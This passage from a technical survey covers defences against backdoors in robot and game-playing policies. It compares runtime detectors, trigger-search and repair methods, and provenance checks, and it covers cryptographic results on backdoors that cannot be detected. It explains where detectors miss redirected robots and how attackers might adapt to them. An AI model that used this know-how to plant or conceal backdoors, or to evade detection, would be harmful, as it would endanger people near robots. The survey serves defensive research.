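TMT detected 83.4% of GoBA rollouts and 73.6% of DropVLA rollouts. The next-best rate on GoBA was 42.9%, from a detector that flagged just as many clean rollouts, and the next-best rate on DropVLA was 26.0%. Detectors of disrupted behaviour have little to detect in GoBA rollouts because the redirected robot moves smoothly.

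At TMT's false alarm rate of 8.6% on GoBA, a robot that received 100 unfamiliar tasks would stop needlessly about nine times. When TMT caught the DropVLA attack, the alarm came an average of 5.7 queries after the trigger appeared. Each query produces a whole action chunk, so the robot would probably have dropped the cup already. With GoBA, the average delay was only 0.3 queries, early enough to stop the arm before it moved the box.

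In the table, DUP-MS and FIPER had AUCs of almost exactly zero on BadVLA, which means triggered rollouts nearly always scored lower than clean ones. Both detectors missed this difference because they flag only high scores. A rule that also flagged unusually low scores might have caught most of these attacks.

### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers call their comparison post hoc, so they did not fix the whole analysis before seeing the data. They also set up all the rival detectors themselves. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but another team might get better performance from methods such as FIPER.

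The DropVLA result is not a fair test of TrustVLA's claims, because half of the trigger is a word and Fu and colleagues claim success only against visual triggers. The GoBA result is stronger evidence against those claims, because the toxic-warning box is a visible object that takes up a small part of the image. Fu and colleagues exclude triggers that cannot be separated from the objects in the task, and a box that the robot picks up might count as one. Even if it does, TrustVLA also flagged more than half of the clean rollouts in this test, so it could not reliably recognise normal operation either.

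Even when the researchers gave TrustVLA clean rollouts from all the tasks, it caught only 18.6% of GoBA rollouts and 10.0% of DropVLA rollouts, with false alarm rates of about 22%, so unfamiliar tasks don't explain its poor results. The uncertainty pattern it relies on probably reflects how BadVLA and INFUSE change a model, and may be absent from backdoors that work differently.

TMT had an advantage over the other detectors because its transition score monitored a layer pair chosen after an incident on a familiar task. The headline figures therefore measure how well TMT detects a backdoor that the defender has already encountered. If the trigger first appears during an unfamiliar task, no layer pair has been chosen yet, and TMT has only its token score. On unfamiliar tasks, the token score alone caught all BadVLA rollouts but only 15.2% of DropVLA rollouts and 0.6% of GoBA rollouts.

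TMT's lead over other methods also depends on the robot model. On π0.5, TMT detected 87.7% of GoBA rollouts with no false alarms, while FIPER detected 86.7% with a false alarm rate of 8.0%. On VLA-Adapter, a smaller VLA, TMT detected 83.3% and ReDiffuser detected 79.7%, both with few false alarms. The paper describes these results as preliminary, but they suggest that repurposed failure detectors can work well on some policies.

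TMT flags GoBA almost as soon as the toxic-warning box appears, but the published comparison does not show whether TMT is responding to the backdoor or to an unfamiliar object. A further test could check this by placing a harmless new object of about the same size on the table. In a small test of this kind, Fu and colleagues added a plain white or grey patch to 40 rollouts of one task, and TrustVLA raised no alarms.

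### Why familiar tasks make detectors look better

A detector with clean data from the robot's current task can flag almost anything new as suspicious. Suppose clean rollouts of familiar tasks score between 1 and 3, and a trigger adds 4. A threshold of 3.5 separates the clean rollouts from the triggered ones, which score between 5 and 7. But if an unfamiliar task adds 5, its clean rollouts score between 6 and 8, and the detector flags all of them. Raising the threshold to 9 would stop these false alarms but miss every triggered rollout of the familiar tasks.

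The GoBA results show the same problem. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate and the false alarm rate. "Familiar" means the detector had clean rollouts from every task in the test.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 80.4% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 0.0% |
| RND | 85.8% / 3.4% | 0.6% / 37.4% |
| LogpZO | 99.6% / 11.6% | 0.3% / 41.4% |
| FIPER | 69.6% / 3.8% | 5.1% / 1.1% |
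| TMT, token score alone | 95.4% / 0.4% | 0.6% / 1.1% |
| TMT, transition score alone | 88.8% / 0.2% | 83.4% / 7.4% |
| TMT, both scores | 95.4% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% |

A study that tested only familiar tasks could reasonably have recommended LogpZO or TMT's token score. On unfamiliar tasks, both miss nearly every attack.

Detectors can fail on new tasks even when their scores still mostly separate triggered rollouts from clean ones. On unfamiliar tasks in GoBA, STRIP had an AUC of 0.94, so triggered rollouts usually scored higher than clean ones. But it caught only 4.0% of triggered rollouts because its threshold, set on familiar tasks, was too high. Resetting the threshold with a few clean rollouts from the new task might have fixed this. RND and LogpZO had a worse problem because clean rollouts of unfamiliar tasks tended to score higher than triggered ones. This may be because a redirected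 robot makes a short, simple movement with the box, while a robot in a clean rollout carries out a long task with many unfamiliar positions.

TMT's transition score held up much better. It measures how the network changes its tokens from one layer to the next, and this may vary less between tasks than the tokens themselves, which depend directly on the scene. However, the score may also have held up better because the earlier incident was used to choose which layers to monitor. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the test with a pair of layers chosen without using any triggered rollout.

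Results on familiar tasks are still relevant to a factory robot that repeats the same few jobs, since its owner can record clean rollouts of them all. The owner of a household robot can't record every task in advance. Detectors of ordinary robot failures have the same problem. According to *ActProbe* (2026), those that use a policy's internal features overfit to their training tasks and do worse on new ones. Its own detector uses only the motions the policy outputs.

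## Detecting a backdoor from the robot's actions

A defender who can't read the model's internal state can still check the robot's actions for signs of a backdoor, because a backdoor has to change those actions to do any harm. This requires no written reasoning from the model and no knowledge of the trigger. But it is hard to decide which actions are suspicious, because an action that is wrong in one situation is often right in another.

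### Scoring drift in the action probabilities

At each step, a game-playing policy gives every available action a probability. *BehaviorGuard*, a defence due to appear at the AI conference IJCAI 2026, compares these probabilities with their usual values. Its central claim is that a backdoor shifts them even when no trigger is present. The same network has to play well and also switch to the attacker's action when the trigger appears, and the paper argues that the conflict between these requirements leaves a lasting bias.

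The drift score for one step is

D = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose a game has three actions with mean probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the policy outputs 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the drift is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If it outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the drift is ½(36 + 6.25 + 12.25), or about 27.

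To judge a whole run, the detector averages the drift and counts how often the drift takes values that were rare in clean runs. It scales both figures by their normal variation, adds them, and raises an alarm if the result is above the 95th percentile for clean runs. About one clean run in twenty would therefore trigger a false alarm. On four Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors, the detector's AUC was above 0.90.

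In contests between two agents, however, the drift of clean policies varied widely because their opponents varied, while the drift of policies with the BackdooRL backdoor was unusually uniform. The researchers therefore added a measure of how abruptly the drift pattern changes from step to step. They tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes in each of three contests. At a false alarm rate of 1%, adding the measure raised the detection rate from 45–52% to 88–92%.

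These results are good evidence that the detector picks up an active backdoor, but they provide little evidence about drift without a trigger, because the contest figures compare triggered episodes with clean ones. The paper also describes a backdoored policy as "indistinguishable from a clean model on benign inputs", which contradicts its central claim. A defender would need an untampered policy for the same task to measure such drift. A defender with only the downloaded policy would have to take the normal values from that policy's own runs, which would already include any lasting bias.

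### Replacing suspect actions

BehaviorGuard also intervenes while the policy is running. If the drift stays above its 95th percentile for five steps in a row, it starts replacing the policy's actions, each with a probability of 50%. The replacement is the most common action at the same step in clean runs.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
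| Breakout, score | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders, score | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest, score | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong, score | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Blocking contest, wins | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo contest, wins | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Ant race, wins | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Cooperative team (QMIX), wins | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| Cooperative team (COMA), wins | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

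QMIX and COMA are two methods of training a team of agents. The defence hardly affected performance when no trigger was present. It also restored full performance against an attack that keeps its altered rewards within the normal range. Two earlier defences recovered only 64% and 72% of the lost performance against that attack.

The size of the recovery is surprising because the replacement actions depend only on how much time has passed. In Breakout, the software moves the paddle the way it usually moved at that moment in earlier games, regardless of where the ball is now. The policy still chooses about half of the actions, which may be enough to correct the others. This method would be riskier on a robot arm, because replaying a typical motion from an earlier run could drive the gripper into a cup that someone has since moved.

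The five-step delay also leaves little time to spare, since seven bad steps in a row can make an Atari agent fail.

The researchers leave to future work both continuous actions and attackers who train a backdoor to keep its drift low. The formula needs a separate probability for each action, which is available for button presses but usually not for motor commands. However, the paper describes its two-agent contests as a continuous-action setting, so it is unclear how far the method already extends. OpenVLA assigns probabilities to bins of motion, so a developer could try the score on it, but π0 produces no such probabilities.

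### Scoring each step as it happens

*PolicyGuard*, published at ICML in 2026, works with less access. It needs only the state the agent observes and the action it takes. Its score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from recorded examples and attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is small near the examples and grows with distance from them. With a single noise-free example at distance d, it would be

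variance = 1 − exp(−d² / γ²)

where γ sets how quickly familiarity fades. If γ is 1, a step at distance 0.5 has a variance of 0.22, and a step at distance 2 has a variance of 0.98.

The researchers collect 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. At each step, a recurrent network condenses the current state and action, along with what came before, into a list of numbers. The Gaussian process learns to predict the episode's final reward from these lists. The detector uses only the variance of each prediction, not the predicted reward.

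The model takes complete episodes as input, but a monitor has to run before the episode ends, so PolicyGuard attaches endings from recorded episodes to the steps so far. It calculates the variance of the current step with each ending and averages the middle half of the results. Detection got worse with fewer than 64 endings.

The tests used the first few steps after the trigger appeared, when there would still be time to intervene. The average AUC was 0.856 on three Atari games with TrojDRL and 0.859 on four two-agent contests with BackdooRL. STRIP, an older detector that needs the action probabilities, scored higher on the Atari games, at 0.900.

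PolicyGuard clearly outperformed STRIP against a cruder type of backdoor, in which ordinary program code checks for the trigger and hands control to a separate, bad policy. On the Atari games, STRIP's AUC fell to 0.482, no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard's was 0.868. Inspecting the main policy's weights would not reveal this backdoor because it isn't in them, but the agent still behaves differently when the trigger appears.

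Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard flagged 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout. It also flagged about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would contain about 20 false alarms, and a robot that stopped at each one would rarely finish a task. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many false alarms but delay the response.

The researchers also tested attackers who know about the detector. In two contests, they adjusted the malicious actions until the Gaussian process scored them as normal. The backdoor then either could not be implanted or damaged the agent's normal play and raised the uncertainty well above its usual level. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one way an attacker could adapt.

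PolicyGuard raises an alarm but does not act on it. The paper suggests switching to a safe default action after an alarm, or combining the detector with a defence that repairs the input. All the tests were in simulation. Detection fell sharply when the researchers added strong random noise to the states, which is a concern for use with real sensors.

The score also combines the action with the state. A patch on the screen makes the state unusual, so the patch might cause an alarm rather than the agent's behaviour. Running an untampered policy with the patch on screen would show whether the patch alone raises an alarm.

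### How robot failure detectors work

Detecting ordinary policy failures is a related problem that involves no attacker. A policy trained on demonstrations can fail when the scene differs from its training data, and an operator wants a warning before that happens. Nobody can list every possible failure in advance, so many detectors learn only from successful rollouts and flag departures from them.

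*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector that combines two scores. One measures how unfamiliar an observation is, using random network distillation. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those lists for observations from successful rollouts. Its error is low for familiar scenes and high for new ones, so the error serves as the score.

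FIPER's other score measures the policy's uncertainty. The software samples many action chunks from the policy for the same observation, sorts the motions into bins and calculates the entropy. With eight samples, the entropy is ln 2 (0.69) if four go left around an obstacle and four go right, and ln 8 (2.08) if all eight fall into different bins. Variance would be a poor substitute because it is also high when the policy simply has two good routes.

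FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores stay high over a short period. Across three simulated tasks and two on real robots, it flagged 91% of failed rollouts and 35% of successful ones. The false alarm rate was high partly because the test was difficult and included successes in scenes the researchers had deliberately changed. When either score alone could raise the alarm, FIPER flagged every failure but also 95% of the successes.

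*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents logpZO, which computes a score from the observation alone. A network trained on successful rollouts learns to turn each observation into a list of numbers that looks like random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce numbers farther from zero, so the score is the sum of the squares. If the list had only two numbers, familiar observations would score 2 on average, while one that became (3, −4) would score 25.

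The alarm threshold changes over the course of the task, since some stages normally score higher than others. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot, using the best-performing score in each test. LogpZO was the most consistent of the scores tested. Its alarms often came at a visible mistake, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

### When the robot does the wrong task well

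A redirected robot, such as one that fetches the cookies instead of the soup, can produce observations that look like those of a successful rollout. The policy may also be certain about its next motion, which keeps the entropy low.

LogpZO might also miss the change because the gripper opens and closes in much the same way for soup and cookies. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images.

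Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, distinguished erratic failures from confident ones, such as putting an object in the wrong place without hesitation. Their detector for erratic behaviour compares successive plans where they overlap in time. If a policy plans eight motions, carries out four and plans again, the last four motions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one. The method relies on the hypothesis, given in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), that large differences between such plans are associated with later failure.

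In tests where most failures were consistent rather than erratic, comparing plans caught 44% of the failures. Adding a vision-language model that was given the video and the task raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

A backdoor that switches on halfway through a task might cause one large difference between plans, when the arm changes target. If the trigger is on the table from the start, even that difference is missing, because the arm heads for the wrong object from the beginning.

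*TMT* compared FIPER and LogpZO on redirected VLAs, and both did badly, but it ran FIPER with only the observation score. The result therefore doesn't show how well action entropy would detect a redirected robot.

### The wrong object in the basket

Suppose the triggered robot puts the packet of cookies in the basket instead of the can of alphabet soup. With invented but plausible numbers, a monitor might record the following:

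| Measurement | Soup, as instructed | Cookies, after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways motion in the first reach | 8 cm left | 6 cm right |
| Gripper width after grasping | 6.5 cm | 4 cm |
| Top speed | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| Difference between successive plans | Small | Small |
| Entropy of sampled motions | Low | Low |
| Gripper closes and opens | Once each | Once each |
| Place of release | Above the basket | Above the basket |

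Only the first two measurements change, and whether they look suspicious depends on the monitor's baseline. If the soup is always in the same place, the usual sideways motion might average 8 cm to the left, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The triggered motion is then 14 standard deviations from the average, so almost any detector would flag it.

In a home, the soup could be anywhere, so over many rollouts the sideways motion might average zero with a standard deviation of 8 cm. Moving 6 cm to the right would then be only 0.75 standard deviations from the mean. The gripper width wouldn't stand out either, because 4 cm is normal for a packet and is wrong only because the user asked for a can. Limits on speed and force wouldn't help, since the arm moves no faster and grips no harder than usual.

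A checker that has the instruction could wait for the gripper to close, use the camera to identify the object, and, if it isn't the soup, stop the arm before it reaches the basket. The checker also needs to check the destination, since another backdoor might make the robot put the right can in the bin.

### Checking the action against the instruction

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of checking. It took recordings of successful robot tasks and paired half of them with a different instruction of the same type. For example, a recording of a robot lifting a red block might be paired with "lift the blue block". The robot completes a task in every recording, so a detector that ignores the instruction can do no better than chance.

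The checker is a vision-language model that receives the instruction and a few images from the rollout. In simulation, using a single camera, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4o using the same camera. On recordings of real robots, the best version was right only 74% of the time, even after further training on such recordings. About one in four of its judgments was therefore wrong, which is too many for a checker that can stop a robot on its own.

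*Guardian* (2025), another checker based on a vision-language model, caught 85% of rollouts in which the robot handled the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which it left the right object in the wrong position or state.

Neither study included a backdoor, though a redirected rollout poses nearly the same problem, because the robot moves competently but doesn't follow the instruction. The checkers would probably do better against the backdoor with the cookies than against one that keeps the same object and changes only where the robot puts it. They also judge images from the rollout after the robot has acted. To prevent harm, a checker would have to reach a verdict after the grasp and before the release, often within a few seconds. In 2024, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer Agia and colleagues' video questions.

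## Finding and removing a backdoor before deployment

A developer who examines a policy before release can take days, whereas a runtime monitor may have only seconds to stop the robot after the trigger appears. The developer can also work in simulation, where the robot's actions can't injure anyone. The three tasks are to decide whether the policy has a backdoor, recover the trigger, and repair the policy.

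Detecting a backdoor, identifying its trigger and removing it are separate tasks, and completing one does not complete the others. Odd internal activity might convince a developer that a policy has a backdoor without revealing that a red mug activates it. Once the developer knows about the mug, they still have to stop the policy from responding to it. Finding the trigger also comes closest to proving that the backdoor exists, because anyone can then reproduce the misbehaviour. A failed search is much weaker evidence that there is no backdoor, because the trigger may be something the developer never tried.

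### Training an opponent to find the trigger

In the BackdooRL attack, an opponent triggers the backdoor by taking a particular sequence of actions over several steps. Each action of a simulated humanoid consists of 17 numbers, so even a ten-step sequence has 170, and the defender does not know how long the trigger lasts. Trying sequences at random would rarely find it.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead trains an opponent to find the trigger. The opponent's reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward, so it learns by reinforcement to make the suspect do badly. In each run, the opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant. It then stands still for 50 steps while the software adds up the suspect's rewards, because a triggered agent takes time to fail. A run counts as a hit if the humanoid falls or the ant loses an unusually large amount of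 reward.

A single run often misses a backdoor. In the hardest ant tests, the opponent found a trigger in only 11.6% of runs. At that rate, 38 independent runs would have a 99% chance of finding a trigger. The opponent never found a trigger in a clean agent, so with enough runs the method classified every backdoored and clean agent correctly.

The sequences it found often differed from the attacker's, but they made the agent fail in much the same way. To repair the agent, the researchers replaced the bad actions in the failed runs with ones that earned more reward, then retrained the agent on a mix of these corrected runs and normal ones. Agents repaired this way won at least 3% more often than agents repaired by ordinary fine-tuning.

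### Searching a tree of possible triggers

*Plan2Cleanse* (May 2026) replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The defender needs a simulator but no access to the policy's weights. In the contests between two agents, the search works roughly as follows:

1. The software picks an action for the opponent, simulates the suspect's response and records how much reward the suspect loses.
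2. It adds the action to a tree as a branch and extends the branch with further actions, up to 10 steps for humanoids and 60 for ants.
3. It scores each branch by the most harmful continuation found so far, since one is enough to reveal a trigger.
4. It returns to the branches with the highest scores, while still trying some actions at random.

Because the actions are continuous, the software can't try them all, so it concentrates on the region around the most harmful action found so far. For example, if an action is a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 did more harm than 0.2 or 0.9, the software next tries a number between 0.35 and 0.7, the range closer to 0.5 than to the other two. Each new attempt divides that range further.

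#### What counts as a hit

The test for a hit depends on the task. A humanoid has to fall. In a simulated mobile phone network, a malicious device has to disconnect another device that had a stable signal. For ants, the software first plays 500 random sequences and calculates the median loss of reward and the median distance from that median. A hit must exceed

median loss + 4 × 1.4826 × median distance

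If the median loss were 10 and the median distance 2, a sequence would have to cost the ant more than about 21.9.

These rules look only for what the developer counts as harm. *BehaviorGuard* criticises reward-based defences because rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active. A robot that puts the soup in the basket but hits someone's hand on the way may still earn full reward. The developer can add a penalty for collisions to the search, but only if they anticipate this kind of harm.

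The Atari version of the search instead locates a trigger that already appears in some of the frames. The software divides each frame into 49 cells and repaints them one at a time. If only one cell changes the policy's action when repainted, that cell gets a vote, and the cell with the most votes is the suspected trigger. In a test with a square trigger, 14 of 15 votes went to the trigger's location. Because some of the test frames already contained the trigger, the result doesn't show that the method can find one that hasn't yet appeared.

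#### How often the search succeeds

The table shows the share of searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. In the mobile network, the researchers varied how reliably the trigger activated the backdoor.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
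| Mobile network, trigger works moderately often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies. Its advantage over PolicyCleanse is partly due to the limit on episodes, since PolicyCleanse had found triggers in about 80% of humanoid searches when it had 3,000 episodes. Random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse on the ant backdoors, so they were evidently easy to set off by accident.

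Repeating a search reduces the chance of missing a trigger. If each search has a 26.5% chance of missing a trigger that rarely works, three independent searches would have only a 2% chance of all missing it. The real chance may be higher, because a trigger that one search misses is probably hard for the others to find too.

#### Protecting the policy without retraining it

Plan2Cleanse leaves the backdoor in the weights. While the policy runs, the software checks whether the opponent's action is close to one the search marked as dangerous. If so, it runs 500 short simulations from the current state, using slight variations on the policy's own actions, and carries out the first action of the best simulation.

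With the trigger present, Plan2Cleanse's planning ahead raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, while PolicyCleanse's retraining raised it to 39.7%. A humanoid without a backdoor won 47.0% of the time, so planning ahead must have improved the agent's play as well as countering the backdoor. Retraining worked better on ants, which won 40.3% of the time with PolicyCleanse and 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse.

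Each replanned action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in these contests, so a robot would need a fast and reasonably accurate simulator of its surroundings. Replanning would also not protect the robot from a trigger that the search had missed, because it starts only when the software recognises a danger.

#### Applying the search to a VLA

Neither study searched for triggers in a vision-language-action model. A developer could search for them by placing objects in a simulated scene, adding words to the instruction and changing the arm's starting position. But 1,000 objects and 1,000 words make a million object-word pairs, which would take a single simulator almost two years to test at one minute per rollout.

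Tree search avoids testing every input by pursuing those that partly work, so it would have difficulty finding a trigger that had no effect until every part was present. Current combined triggers may be easier to find. In the BackdoorVLA attack, the popcorn container and the word "magic" each often activated the backdoor alone, so a search could have found one without the other.

### Recovering the trigger from failed runs

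*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from runs in which the agent failed. One model identifies the moments that contributed most to each failure. A second step hides as much of the agent's input as possible at those moments without changing its action. If the agent still makes the same bad move when it receives only a small square in the corner of the screen, that square is probably the trigger.

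SHINE then retrains the agent to do well when the trigger is present and to stay close to its old behaviour when the trigger is absent. In a contest where one humanoid tries to block another, the backdoored agent won 17.9% of games in an environment containing the trigger. Retraining without identifying the trigger raised this to 27.8% but lowered the win rate in clean games from 49.8% to 38.4%. SHINE raised the win rate with the trigger to 48.2% and left the clean win rate almost unchanged. It also did little harm to agents that had no backdoor, so a user could apply it without first finding out whether an agent was clean.

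According to its paper, SHINE works after a backdoor has fired, and 20 failed runs were enough. That many failures are acceptable in a video game but not for a robot handling hot oil. SHINE suits pre-release testing only if the trigger happens to appear during the tests. *Plan2Cleanse* also reports failing to reproduce SHINE's published results on Atari games, despite using the official code and corresponding with SHINE's first author.

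### Why general repairs often fail

A developer who hasn't found the trigger can still try to repair the policy. The simplest method is to fine-tune it on clean data, but that data contains no triggered examples, so it doesn't directly penalise the policy for opening the gripper when a mug appears. Fu and colleagues confirmed that INFUSE, which was designed to survive clean fine-tuning, did so in two LIBERO suites. Afterwards, the policy completed about 98% of tasks without the trigger and none of 1,000 with it.

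Pruning removes parts of the network that appear suspicious, in the hope that the backdoor depends on parts the normal task doesn't need. Fu and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, but it damaged the policies too much to be a useful repair. One INFUSE model completed none of 500 clean rollouts, and another completed 77 of 179. Most of these tests stopped early, so the exact rates are uncertain.

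Pruning may work better on small networks. *BIRD*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, presents a way to detect and remove backdoors in game-playing agents using a clean environment and no knowledge of the attack. *Plan2Cleanse* describes BIRD as removing neurons sensitive to the backdoor. In its comparison, the repair changed the policy's Breakout score from 22.9 to 19.9 without the trigger and from 16.3 to 19.9 with it.

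Weight auditing compares the suspect model with the clean model it came from. Fu and colleagues ranked the model's components by how much their weights had changed and reset the 20% that had changed most. For BadVLA, the trigger still eliminated an average of 99.9% of clean success after the reset, so the repair had almost no effect.

For INFUSE, the average was 60.1%. Auditing raised triggered success from zero to 77.2% in the suite that varies object layout, but only to 1.0% in the suite that varies the goal. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights, so a large change doesn't reliably show where a backdoor is. Resetting more than 20% might remove more of the backdoor, but would also undo more of what the robot had learned. The method also needs a trustworthy base model, because if the attacker planted the backdoor there, the weights that store it may look unchanged.

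### Teaching the policy to ignore a known trigger

*TMT*, the source of the detector that watches changes between a model's layers, also describes a much more successful repair. It uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself:

1. The developer makes two copies of the backdoored policy, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that will learn.
2. A simulator runs two versions of the same scene, one with the trigger and one without.
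3. The teacher chooses actions from the clean scene, and the simulator carries out those actions in both.
4. The student learns to produce the teacher's clean action from either scene.

If o is the clean observation and o′ the matching observation with the trigger, training minimises

‖S(o) − T(o)‖² + ‖S(o′) − T(o)‖²

where S and T are the action chunks that the student and teacher output. The first term preserves normal behaviour. The second teaches the student to act as though the trigger were absent. The developer needs no separate clean policy, because the backdoored one already behaves well in the clean scene.

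| Attack | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 95.5% |

These success rates come from LIBERO's suite of long tasks, and the paper calls them preliminary. The main limitation is that the developer must reproduce the trigger to create the second scene, which someone who has just downloaded a policy usually can't do. The trigger might come from a search or from an image saved when a runtime detector raised an alarm.

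An approximate copy of the trigger might not be enough to remove a backdoor. PolicyCleanse improved its agents using sequences that differed from the attacker's, but some VLA backdoors respond only to an object of a particular size. Training the student to ignore an object of the wrong size could leave the real trigger working. A second backdoor with a different trigger could also survive, because the paired scenes would contain no examples of it.

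### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected, even with better search methods, given standard assumptions from cryptography. Its results are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

They consider a dishonest training service that delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. The key lets the service slightly alter any input to get the answer it wants from the classifier. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible input.

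The first result covers defenders who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves differently only when the input carries a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor by testing. This method works for any classifier, and the backdoor can be made to survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning.

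The second result covers defenders who can also read the weights and the training data, but only for some simple types of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. The service uses the agreed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers used to start training. To tell these numbers from untampered ones, a defender would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

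The theorems rule out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but several detectors find BadVLA easily. The second theorem doesn't cover networks as complex as a VLA. The first might extend to robot policies that receive digital inputs, but a real camera would probably not preserve a signature stored in exact pixel values.

### A defence with a proof

In the same year, Bharti, Zhang, Singla and Zhu published *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the image-cleaning defence described earlier that missed the missing-brick trigger in Breakout. The defence keeps only the part of each observation that fits the patterns found in clean data (the "safe subspace"). It doesn't try to decide whether a policy has a backdoor.

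Suppose an observation has two numbers that are always equal in clean data, such as (3, 3) or (5, 5). A trigger changes (3, 3) to (5, 1). Cleaning replaces this with the closest point whose two numbers are equal, which is (3, 3), so it removes the trigger completely. If the trigger instead changed the observation to (9, 9), the result would fit the pattern and cleaning would leave it unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if the defender has access to a clean environment, the policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, and the trigger is a change to the observation rather than an opponent's behaviour. The example adds another condition, that the trigger must not fit the safe patterns, as the missing brick did.

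The method works well when its conditions hold. The *Plan2Cleanse* comparison gave it 12,000 steps of clean data, and it scored 21.5 in Breakout with the trigger present, the best of the four defences tested. A robot arm that outputs continuous motions and has a mug as its trigger would not meet the conditions as they stand.

#### Why the two results are compatible

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a defender can't always tell whether a model has a backdoor. Bharti and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes stop a backdoor from activating without knowing whether it exists. A defender can therefore use this kind of defense on every model without testing for backdoors first, though it won't stop every kind of backdoor.

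The two results also rest on different assumptions. Bharti and colleagues restrict what the trigger can be, whereas the attacker in the undetectability proofs designs the trigger with the defence in mind. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves discuss a defence that adds random noise to every input, which works if the defender knows how large the trigger's alteration can be. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the alteration larger, and adding enough noise to remove the larger alteration might make the model useless on normal inputs.

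### Checking where the policy came from

If testing can't rule out a backdoor in a policy, a developer can check the policy's provenance by tracing its data, software and weights back to their sources and confirming that nobody has altered them since. The developer doesn't need to recognise a backdoor to do this.

The simplest check is to compare digital fingerprints. The publisher lists a short code calculated from the checkpoint file, and the user recalculates it after downloading. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, so this would expose tampering with the stored weights after publication. It would not expose a dishonest publisher, who would calculate the code from the backdoored file.

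Checking the training itself takes more work. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verifiable delegation, in which a training service supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The proof must cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. The customer could supply the numbers, the service could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly.

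Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method also suits only a service that rents out computing power, because if the customer relies on the service to choose the data and design the training, there is no agreed procedure to check.

| Where the backdoor enters | What a provenance check could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the stored weights after release | Fingerprints reveal the change | Changes in the robot's memory after the check |
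| A training service departs from the agreed procedure | A proof of correct training fails | High cost, and services that choose the procedure |
| A publisher releases a backdoored checkpoint | Records identify the publisher | The user must still decide whether to trust them |
| A training library contains malicious code | Fingerprints reveal an unofficial copy | Malicious code in the official version |
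| Contributors add doctored demonstrations | Records identify who supplied each recording | Somebody must judge the contributors or their recordings |

The last row is the hardest for robotics. If the agreed dataset includes recordings in which the arm fetches cookies instead of soup, an honest service will train a backdoored policy and prove that it trained correctly on that dataset. A developer can avoid this by recording every demonstration in-house, but would give up the thousands of shared datasets that make robot learning affordable for small teams. The developer would still need to check the base model, because its publisher may have trained it on recordings from strangers.

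## What changes on a physical robot

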